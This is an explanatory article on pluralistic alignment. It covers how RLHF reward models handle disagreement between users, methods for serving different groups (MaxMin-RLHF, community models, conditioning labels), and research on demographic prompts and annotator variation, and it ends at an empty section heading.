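# Scaling pluralistic alignment from a few groups to millions of users

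## Why one set of preferences does not fit every user

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering an AI model to respect differences in people's values and preferences instead of averaging them away. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write a response to the text (the prompt) a user types. A developer first trains such a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then trains it further on human judgments about which responses are good. Disagreement between people becomes a technical problem in this second stage.

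At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse. Far fewer people provide the judgments used to train the models, and they disagree with one another.

### How comparisons shape a model's answers

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference comparison. The developer collects many comparisons and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score how much people will like a response. The developer then uses these scores in place of human judgments, adjusting the language model (called the "policy" in this role) so that its responses score higher.

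A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out as part of a survey that treats alignment as a kind of voting. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

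The predicted probability that a person prefers one response over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher, and it grows when the rejected response scores higher.

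Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 60 of 100 users prefer A while 40 prefer B. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B gives A a probability of 0.6, so it is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer then trains the policy only to maximize reward, and the policy gives A with probability p, its average reward is r(B) + 0.41p, which is highest at p = 1. The policy therefore always gives A, and the 40 users who prefer B get the answer they like less every time they ask. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show the same effect with a majority of 51% against 49% in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the complete loss of the minority's answer preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of training methods, states the general result as a theorem.

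In practice developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model they started from, so total collapse occurs only in the limit where the penalty vanishes. Halpern and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power β. The policy then gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, which happens to match the users' preferences, but 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had given B nine times in ten, β = 1 would leave A at only 14%, although most users prefer it. Xiao and colleagues' main objection is that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.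 They propose a different penalty that favours variety in the responses and makes the policy's proportions match the reward model's.

Matching the proportions satisfies fewer people than always giving A. If every user gets A with probability 0.6, then on average 24 of the 60 users who prefer A and 24 of the 40 who prefer B get the answer they like less. That is 48 people, compared with 40 if everyone gets A. No policy that treats all 100 users alike can average fewer than 40, so doing better requires knowing something about who is asking.

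The fitted gap of 0.41 also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. A 60/40 split could come from 100 people who each choose A six times in ten, or from 60 who always choose A and 40 who always choose B. The formula gives both the same gap, and developers usually treat conflicting choices as noise around one shared opinion. Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel, so the 40 may care a great deal while the 60 hardly care at all. When there are more than two answers, Halpern and colleagues explain, an idealized reward model gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Answers that most people find acceptable do well under this rule, and critics have long objected that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

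### How much people disagree about AI responses

The 60/40 split is invented, but real disagreement is easy to find. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. In every country, the average preference was near the middle, but many people were well to either side.

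Researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' responses fell almost entirely on the side of secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. This matters for training because people can choose only among the responses they are shown, so comparisons between secular replies can't reveal a preference for a religious one, however many are collected. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Simply asking the model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

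In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed open-ended survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. These percentages probably understate agreement, since the answers averaged 40 words and leaving out a value does not mean rejecting it. Two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values an answer contained. These limitations are less able to explain why people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether AI should behave like a human and whether it should have strict guardrails.

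### Three kinds of pluralism, one question

Developers who accept that people disagree must still decide how a model should handle the disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three possible aims in *Position*, and most later work has kept them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate these aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, by asking whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

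Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinion that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Under this approach, the model includes every reasonable answer in its response. Anyone who asks about the streets reads the arguments for broad expansion, for exemptions and for leaving things alone. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance between a well-supported view and a weak one.

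Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a specified perspective. For example, if a user says that access for people with limited mobility comes first, the model reasons from that priority and might recommend an expansion with exemptions for certain vehicles. To count as steerable, the model must give an answer that follows from the stated priority, not merely a different answer. The developer must also decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to answer with a stereotype.

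Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as people in a target population would. Over a thousand separate requests, it recommends broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions about 300 times and no change about 200 times. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll but rather unsuitable for advising a person, because the advice depends on chance. The model also expresses popular but harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot should match.

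Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. A policy that gives A 60% of the time is distributionally pluralistic, but on average 48 users get the answer they don't prefer. Only steering can give every user the answer they prefer, and most personalization methods are forms of steering.

### Pleasing each user and representing a population

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalization from pluralistic alignment. Personalization means suiting a response to a particular person, while pluralistic alignment means that the system's behaviour represents the preferences of many people, or at least keeps those preferences available. The two may use the same profiles and reward models, but success at one does not establish success at the other, so a system that pleases every individual may not represent everybody.

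Their numerical example shows how a model can match a population's overall answers while getting each group within it wrong. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. Members of the first group choose A with probability 0.8, and members of the second with probability 0.2. A model swaps these, predicting 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Overall it gives A half the time, as the population does, so a test on the total finds no error, even though the prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

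In the 60/40 case, a system can also fail by matching each user's preference. If it gives A to the 60% who prefer A and B to the 40% who prefer B, everyone is content and the overall shares match the population. But no user learns from the system that another answer exists, which raises the worry about echo chambers. A developer might reasonably want this matching for the tone of an email but not for a question about a local referendum.

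Researchers must test a claim about individuals on those individuals. To support a claim about a population, they need a sound sample of it and results broken down by group, even if predictions are good for the users who happened to supply data.

### What five methods store

Five methods for adapting responses to groups or users appear repeatedly in research and products. The clearest difference between them is what the developer has to store for each group or person.

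- Separate models: the developer trains one model per group on that group's comparisons, and stores a full set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for each.
- Conditioning tokens: a label in the input tells one shared model which group or user it is answering. The system stores only the label for each user, and the shared weights carry everything the model has learned about it.
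- Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA: the main model stays frozen, and a small set of added weights changes its behaviour. The system stores one such set per user and swaps it in when that user writes.
- Factored reward models: all users share a few scoring functions, and each user has a personal weighted sum of them. The system stores a handful of numbers per user, the user weights, and must still use the resulting scores to train the policy or to choose among its responses.
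- Retrieved profiles: the system stores text about each user, either past conversations or a written description, and puts the relevant part into the prompt.

An individual user's options include fine-tuning a model, which changes its weights, and storing personal memories, which does not. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning the more heavyweight option.

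### From ten groups to a hundred million people

All five approaches can work for ten groups. A developer can recruit a thousand people from each, collect comparisons for a month and check the results by hand. A developer can't do this for a hundred million individuals, so the system has to rely on whatever people reveal in ordinary use.

Users reveal little about their preferences through feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google software developers who used an internal coding assistant, excluding occasional users. Across roughly 36,000 turns of conversation, the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, which is 0.6% of turns, or about one rating for every two developers. Automated sentiment analysis of their messages found a signal in about 8% of turns, mostly complaints, and agreed with human readers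 in three quarters of the cases they checked. Praise is also rare among ordinary chatbot users. In the conversations studied in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied people often just leave.

Feedback that is rare from any one user can still be plentiful enough across a whole service to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training one on the heart emoji that users occasionally attach to responses. If a hundred million people gave an average of half a rating each, ten equal groups would have five million ratings apiece, but half a rating is too little to learn one person's preferences. Even ten comparisons per person may be too few. Someone who prefers the shorter response 60% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no preference or the opposite one over ten comparisons.

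A comparison is also ambiguous, because the person may have liked the chosen response for its length, its tone or its content. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) treats the shortage of data and this ambiguity as the two main obstacles, and describes a method that tests guesses about why a user made each choice before writing a short persona. Both obstacles are smaller with simulated users, because a researcher can ask them for as many comparisons as the experiment needs and can specify their preferences in advance. Success with simulated users therefore does not show that a method can overcome these obstacles with real people.

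Dividing people into finer groups is a compromise, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that each further division, say from age and gender to age, gender and religion, leaves fewer observations in each group. An apparent difference between two small groups may then be sampling error, and a model trained on it will learn a disagreement that doesn't exist.

Storage grows in proportion to the number of users. Storing one megabyte for each of ten groups takes ten megabytes, while storing the same amount for each of a hundred million users takes 100 terabytes. The service must also find and load the right user's data while that user waits, which is easy for a label but harder for a set of weights.

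New users create a cold-start problem for a system built on individual histories, which has to fall back on an average or ask questions. A system built on groups can serve a new user as soon as it knows the user's group. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly active users in late February 2026 and more than a billion active users five months later, so many people had little or no history with the service, even if the two counts are defined somewhat differently.

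One person's preferences also vary. In the answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read, many people distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, so the same person may want opposite things on the same day. Across a large group, such shifts partly cancel out. In one person's short record, two conflicting choices may reflect a change of mind, a different task or a careless click, and the system needs repeated observations of that person to tell which.

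## Separate models and labels for a handful of groups

Many early methods for pluralistic alignment assume a small number of groups, usually known in advance. They differ mainly in how much the groups share, from a separate model for each group to one model for all of them.

### A model for each group

The simplest method gives each group its own reward model and its own copy of the policy, trained to score well on that reward model. The developer can add a group by collecting its comparisons and repeating the procedure, without changing the existing policies.

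Small groups have the most to gain from separate models. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons predicts a minority's preferences less accurately than a majority's, and that its error for the minority grows as the majority does. Suppose 80% of users choose answer A nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose it two times in ten. The pooled model predicts A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is off by 0.14 for the majority and by 0.56 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90% of users, the error for the minority rises to 0.63.

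*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by having OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with different tastes, then training a single reward model on mixtures of the two. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than a coin toss, while accuracy for the first was 72%.

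MaxMin-RLHF starts with a separate reward model for each group. The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to which. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that gives that user's choices the highest probability, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. With 60 simulated users from two groups, it placed everyone correctly after four rounds. The algorithm then trains one policy for everybody. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

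In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a single review can satisfy both groups.

With the 60 users who prefer A and the 40 who prefer B, the worst-served group does best when the policy gives A exactly half the time, assuming everyone values getting the preferred answer equally and nothing ties the policy to its starting model. This protects the worst-served group, but on average 50 people get the answer they like less, compared with 40 if everyone gets A. The policy would still give A half the time if only one of the 100 users preferred B.

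The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's. For one pair of groups, the policy trained on a ten-to-one mixture won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points. The pattern across all three pairs of groups is more convincing than any one figure. In every pair, the policy trained on the ten-to-one mixture won less than 50% by the minority's standards, while MaxMin-RLHF won more than 54% by each group's standards.

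Later work treats MaxMin-RLHF as a baseline with known drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) proposes a way to combine preferences after training that needs less computation. It argues that MaxMin-RLHF requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable. A developer who wants a steerable model can instead keep the clustering and train a policy for each cluster. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this option as a trade-off between two errors. Larger clusters give each reward model more comparisons to learn from, so it is less likely to be wrong by chance, but it fits each member less closely.

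### A main model with a pool of community models

A developer who builds on another company's model often can't change its weights. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system for this situation. The researchers made six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained each on news or social media text with a left, centre or right-leaning outlook. Each of these community models learns from what its community writes, so the method needs no preference comparisons.

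Each community model writes a comment on the user's question. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways, one for each kind of pluralism. For an Overton response, it summarizes all the comments. For a steerable response, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that. For a distributional response, it computes the probability of each answer once per comment, and the system averages the results with weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

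The gains varied with the task. On US survey questions, ChatGPT matched a demographic group's most common answer 56% of the time with the community models and 53% without them. On an international survey, the gap between the models' answer frequencies and those of real respondents shrank by 15% on average. It shrank by 26% for the United States, where most of the training text came from, but by only 9% for Nigeria.

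The researchers then tested adding a community by training one more model on descriptions of African cultural norms and putting it in the pool. The gap for Nigeria and Kenya shrank by 6.7% on average, and results for unrelated countries held steady. Adding a model for Asian cultures had a similar effect, shrinking the gap for Japan and India by 5.2%. These improvements are modest, but they didn't require retraining any other model.

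However, having its own model does not guarantee that a community influences the main model's final response. Only about half of the community models' comments were reflected at all in that response, and about a third of its sentences had no basis in any comment. The choice of communities also matters. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting can represent a community that has no model, and that equal weights give a viewpoint more influence if it is split across several models. If one of six equally weighted viewpoints gets two models instead of one, then even with no change in anyone's opinion, its influence rises from 17% to 29%.

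Other researchers now use the system mainly as a baseline, as in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025). A newer method performs better on Overton responses, which lay out many views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single three-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for covering more of the viewpoints in a human-reviewed reference set without repeating itself. It beat the modular system by a relative 19.1% and avoids the delay of running several models for each request. The result applies only to Overton responses, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to answer a particular group from its own perspective.

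### A label in the input of one shared model

With conditioning tokens, all groups share one model. A group's label can be several tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

An early version came from research on sentiment analysis, where a program judges whether a text is positive or negative. The sentence "That is just great!" can be either, depending on who writes it. In *UserIdentifier*, Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) gave each user a fixed string of ten random tokens and placed it before everything that user wrote. On film reviews by about 1,000 people, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 52.5%. Random strings worked better than numbering the users, perhaps because two random strings have less in common. A label evidently doesn't have to mean anything, as long as it appears often enough with one person's data during training.

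*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to groups and to a model that writes responses. The groups were 187 subreddits, topic forums on Reddit where members vote on one another's comments. From these votes the researchers built over a million preference comparisons. They counted a comment as preferred if it appeared later than the other and still collected at least twice as many votes. They put the subreddit's name before each question and trained Llama 2 7B, an open model, by direct preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

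Human raters then saw answers from this model and from one trained the same way without labels, and guessed which answer would get more votes in the subreddit. They favoured the labelled model 46.5% of the time and the unlabelled one 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Raters agreed with one another only moderately, and about four in ten were new to the subreddit they judged, so many of the judgments are outsiders' estimates of what a community likes.

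The researchers also tested whether the model used the label. When they replaced the correct subreddit name with a random one, GPT-4 preferred the answers written with the correct name in all five subject areas. But a model trained only to imitate preferred comments, without seeing rejected ones, barely used the label. In a separate test on reward models, adding the label improved the prediction of real votes by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. The gains were probably small because the question often reveals the community. The label helped most when a classifier had trouble guessing the subreddit from the question alone.

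Li and colleagues replace the words of a label with a vector (a list of numbers) for each user. User i's vector is e₀ + oᵢ, where e₀ is common to everyone and oᵢ is that person's own offset. Training adjusts the vectors together with the language model. If nearly everyone values factual accuracy, for example, e₀ can represent that preference, and the offsets need to record only the differences.

A shared model can still neglect a small group. Suppose a group supplies 1% of the comparisons and chooses B 80% of the time, while everybody else chooses A 80% of the time. A reward model's average training loss is 0.500 if it uses the group labels perfectly and 0.509 if it ignores them. Learning the small group's label therefore reduces the loss by less than 2%, even though predictions for that group are badly wrong without it.

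In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Ramesh, Hu and colleagues combine group labels with extra weight for badly served groups. Their algorithm raises a group's weight as the model's errors on that group accumulate and corrects for the group's size, so that each of the group's comparisons changes the model more. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. Two of the five were already behind before preference training, which suggests that the original model handled their answers poorly.

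The aim is the same as in MaxMin-RLHF, but a group label lets the policy give different answers to different groups, so helping one group doesn't automatically mean giving another a worse answer. Ramesh and colleagues still warn that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance the two. They found little advantage over ordinary training when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

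### Predicting a new group's preferences from a few examples

All of these methods require training whenever a group is added. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) tries to remove that step. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict how much a group will like an answer.

The network trains on many groups. In each round, the algorithm picks one group and randomly splits its data in two. The network receives the questions, answers and preference scores in the first part and predicts the scores in the second. Over many rounds, it learns which preferences tend to go together. For a new group, the developer supplies a few answered questions, and the network predicts the group's other preferences without further training. The developer can then use these predictions like a reward model's scores, to choose among responses or train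 a policy.

The researchers tested this on survey questions answered by 22 US demographic groups and by people in 14 countries. Given 15 or 20 example questions from a group it had never seen, the network matched the group's answers 7.1% better than the next best method on the US data and 8.4% better on the international data. That method, which trained the language model itself to learn from examples, took 4.7 times as long to train.

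In this comparison, fine-tuning a separate language model for each group on the same 15 or 20 questions helped somewhat, but a separate reward model for each group did worse, probably because it overfitted the few examples. With so little data, the network's training on other groups helped more than having a model dedicated to one group.

These 15 or 20 examples contain more information than their number suggests, because each one summarizes many people's responses by recording what share of a group chose each answer. The method only had to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers left the question of whether it helps with long written responses to later work. Wu and Bodhwani now list it beside methods that train the language model directly on the full distribution of survey answers.

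### Separate models and labels compared

The methods place different demands on a developer who starts with ten groups and later needs an eleventh.

| Method | What the developer trains | What the system keeps for each group | What a new group requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | A reward model and a policy for each group | A full policy | Comparisons and a new training run |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A reward model for each group and one policy for all | Nothing after training | A new reward model and more training of the shared policy |
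| Community models | A small model for each community | The small model, which runs at every request | Text from the community and one new small model |
| Labels | One shared model | The label | Comparisons and more training of the shared model |
| Prediction from examples | One small network for all groups | A few example answers | A few example answers |

With a separate model for each group, a large group can't outvote a small one, and a mistake in one group's data affects only that group's model. But each model has to learn even what all the groups agree on from its own group's data alone. If ten groups all dislike invented facts and each has 1,000 comparisons, each separate reward model has 1,000 comparisons to learn this from, while a shared model would have 10,000. Separate models make most sense when there are few groups, they disagree about a lot, and each has plenty of data.

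With labels, a shared model can use one group's data to improve its answers for another, but the developer has to check that a label doesn't simply produce stereotyped answers. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the groups hardly differ. If the model's answers for the groups diverge on those questions, they show a disagreement that the groups don't have.

The wording of the label affects this risk. A name such as r/Conservative already has associations from the model's original training. These help when they are accurate, but inaccurate ones produce a stereotype, and a group with few comparisons provides little data to correct it. A random string has no such associations, but it is useless until the model has trained on enough of the group's data.

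### From groups to individuals

A label takes up almost no space, so a developer could give one to every person, but the labels wouldn't help new users. If a random string never appeared in training, the model has no data connecting it to anyone's preferences. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested their classifier on new users with the identifier left out. It scored 50.4% on film reviews and 50.1% on restaurant and business reviews, compared with 50.9% and 49.8% for a model trained without identifiers, so training with identifiers made little difference for new users. The learned vectors of Li and colleagues have the same limitation, because a new user gets only the shared part, e₀. To do better, the developer has to collect that person's comparisons and train again, and a service with a hundred million users would have to do this constantly.

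A group label is available sooner, but it describes the average member. Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each community as if its members agreed. How well demographic labels predict what a person wants has to be tested separately.

Training a separate model for each person fails because each person provides too little data, which Park and colleagues name as the first obstacle to learning individual reward models. The reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained on 15 or 20 examples were unreliable, and those examples were averages over whole groups. Ordinary users rate far fewer responses than that. Training separate models also takes too much computing. The researchers compared methods on about a thousand individuals, but had enough computing power to train separate models for the participants in only one of the 15 surveys.

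Assigning a person to an existing group takes much less data. If members of one group choose A 80% of the time and members of another choose it 20% of the time, the majority of a person's ten choices identifies the right group about 97% of the time. The person then gets the group's model, including any group preferences they don't share.

Zhao and colleagues' network comes closest to serving individuals. For each of 15 survey topics, they gave it 12 answers from each of 100 people and had it predict that person's answers to 18 other questions. It did better than the alternatives across the topics. But the 12 answers were on the same topic as the 18 it predicted, and few chatbot users will answer a dozen survey questions about each subject before discussing it.

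## What annotation data show about group boundaries and intersecting identities

A developer who gives each group a model or a label assumes that named groups, such as women, graduates or people over 60, are the groups that disagree. Researchers can check this assumption with annotation datasets, in which many people, called annotators, judge the same texts and report attributes such as age, gender, race and education. Most of the judgments are about how people perceive a text, such as how offensive a comment is, rather than which chatbot response they prefer. Preferences between responses could divide people differently, so the results apply to them only in part.

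### Demographic labels against past judgments

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text with an arbitrary ID number, which works like a conditioning token for one person. On new texts rated by familiar annotators, the attributes improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference.

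When the model was then tested on annotators it had never seen, their attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Attributes should have helped here, even though an ID can't. If women tend to find a certain kind of comment more offensive, for example, the model could apply that to a woman it has no data on.

The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of attributes nobody else shared. In the intimacy data, for example, only one annotator was a multiracial man in his early forties with a college degree, so those four attributes were enough to identify him. Where many annotators shared a profile, the attributes brought no consistent gain. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. Under either explanation, a profile that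 occurs only once doesn't help a developer serve other users.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a person's ratings can be predicted from their demographics, their past ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of their values that a language model writes from those past ratings. For each kind of information, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings and measured how much the information reduced its error on people left out of training. Past ratings reduced error the most, and value profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit on all four of the larger datasets. Demographics gave a small and mostly insignificant improvement, except on a survey of Americans' political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than value profiles.

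The comparison somewhat favors value profiles because they are built from ratings on the same task. This makes them closer to a summary of past judgments than to values that people stated themselves, and a person with no ratings has no profile. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites separate evidence that values matter, from research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. It also cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time, which limits how well any description of a person can predict their next rating.

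### The ecological fallacy

Inferring an individual's opinion from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting what one member wants. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men find a comment offensive, in a population with equal numbers of each. The 20-point gap is large enough to matter for moderation. But a developer who guesses each person's opinion from gender will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random, and gender accounts for only 4% of the variation in the answers.

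*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on toxic comments. Adding layers for each demographic group to a model that already predicted individual annotators' labels did not significantly improve its predictions. That experiment treated attributes one at a time, so richer profiles might still have helped, but the 2025 experiment combined four attributes and makes this less likely.

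How much a group label helps explain annotations depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race and politics are associated with judgments of hate speech and toxicity, but do not consistently explain how people judge sentiment or the similarity of two words. Direct experience can matter too. In one study they cite, community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

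Language models tend to exaggerate how strongly people's characteristics are related to their opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real ones in two large surveys. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. A developer who puts a political label in the prompt may therefore get answers that fit the stereotype more closely than real people's answers do.

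### What a demographic prompt does to a model's judgments

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether telling a model to answer as a member of a group brings its judgments closer to those of the group's real members. The study used 23 open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. The human data came from three of the five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined. In these, 971 annotators used five-point scales to rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of work emails.

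The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings instead of averages. Their measure, the Earth Mover's Distance, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many points along the scale it moves. If Pₖ is the probability that the model gives to ratings up to point k, and Qₖ is the share of the group's ratings up to that point, then

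distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

score = 1 − distance / 4

A score of 1 means that the two distributions match exactly, and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of the scale. One Reddit comment in the data shows why this is better than an average. Of four men, two chose the second point and two the third. Of four women, two chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. Both groups have the same average rating, but their cumulative shares over the first four points are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women, so the distance between them is 1 and the score is 0.75.

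Without any demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap between how well models matched White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. The base-model gap corresponds to moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the rating scale. Models matched men and women about equally well. The education result was less stable, because on offensiveness nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

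In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used a different method, with four smaller models and four content-moderation datasets, and found a consistent demographic misalignment. They suspect that it comes from the models' pretraining text. The larger racial gap in Occhipinti and colleagues' base models fits that explanation, because those models have only been pretrained.

Occhipinti and colleagues then added a profile with one or two attributes to the prompt and measured how the score changed. Ten of the eleven base models moved closer to the groups named. Of the instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero.

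That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. In the instruction-tuned models, prompts improved the match for White people, men and people with high-school or college education. They worsened it for Asian people, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black people, whose score fell by 0.033. The paper describes this as a move toward majority groups and away from minority groups. It counts women as a minority because it uses the term for groups that known model biases put at a disadvantage.

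Most of the harm occurred on offensiveness, where naming a Black annotator in the prompt lowered the score by 0.074 and naming a woman lowered it by 0.035. Naming a Black woman lowered it by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. This was more than the effect of either attribute alone but less than the sum of the two. On intimacy, only Black annotators had a reliable loss, and on politeness no minority group did.

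The researchers found a reason by comparing each shift with the real difference between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, and the prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to predict more offence for anyone with a named identity.

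The same upward shift helped on politeness. The models initially rated emails at 0.38 on average, well below the human average of 0.58, so almost any increase brought them closer. The improvement had little to do with the groups, since only five of the eleven profiles moved ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. For example, Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but the prompt for them raised the ratings.

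These changes are a fraction of a scale point. They were measured on English texts, using the probabilities of the models' first answer token, and the 23 models did not include the largest commercial ones. Within the range tested, larger models matched annotators better overall, but size had almost no correlation with how much a demographic prompt helped, so a bigger model is not an obvious remedy.

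Wording has more influence. When the researchers had the model state its identity in the first person, as if in an interview, scores for the instruction-tuned models fell by a further 0.020 on average, and the effect became negative for all sixteen single-attribute groups, including White people and men. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that different cues for the same group, such as a name, changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Even the direction of the difference between groups could depend on the cue, so a developer who tests one cue can't assume the results hold for others.

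### Too few people in each intersection

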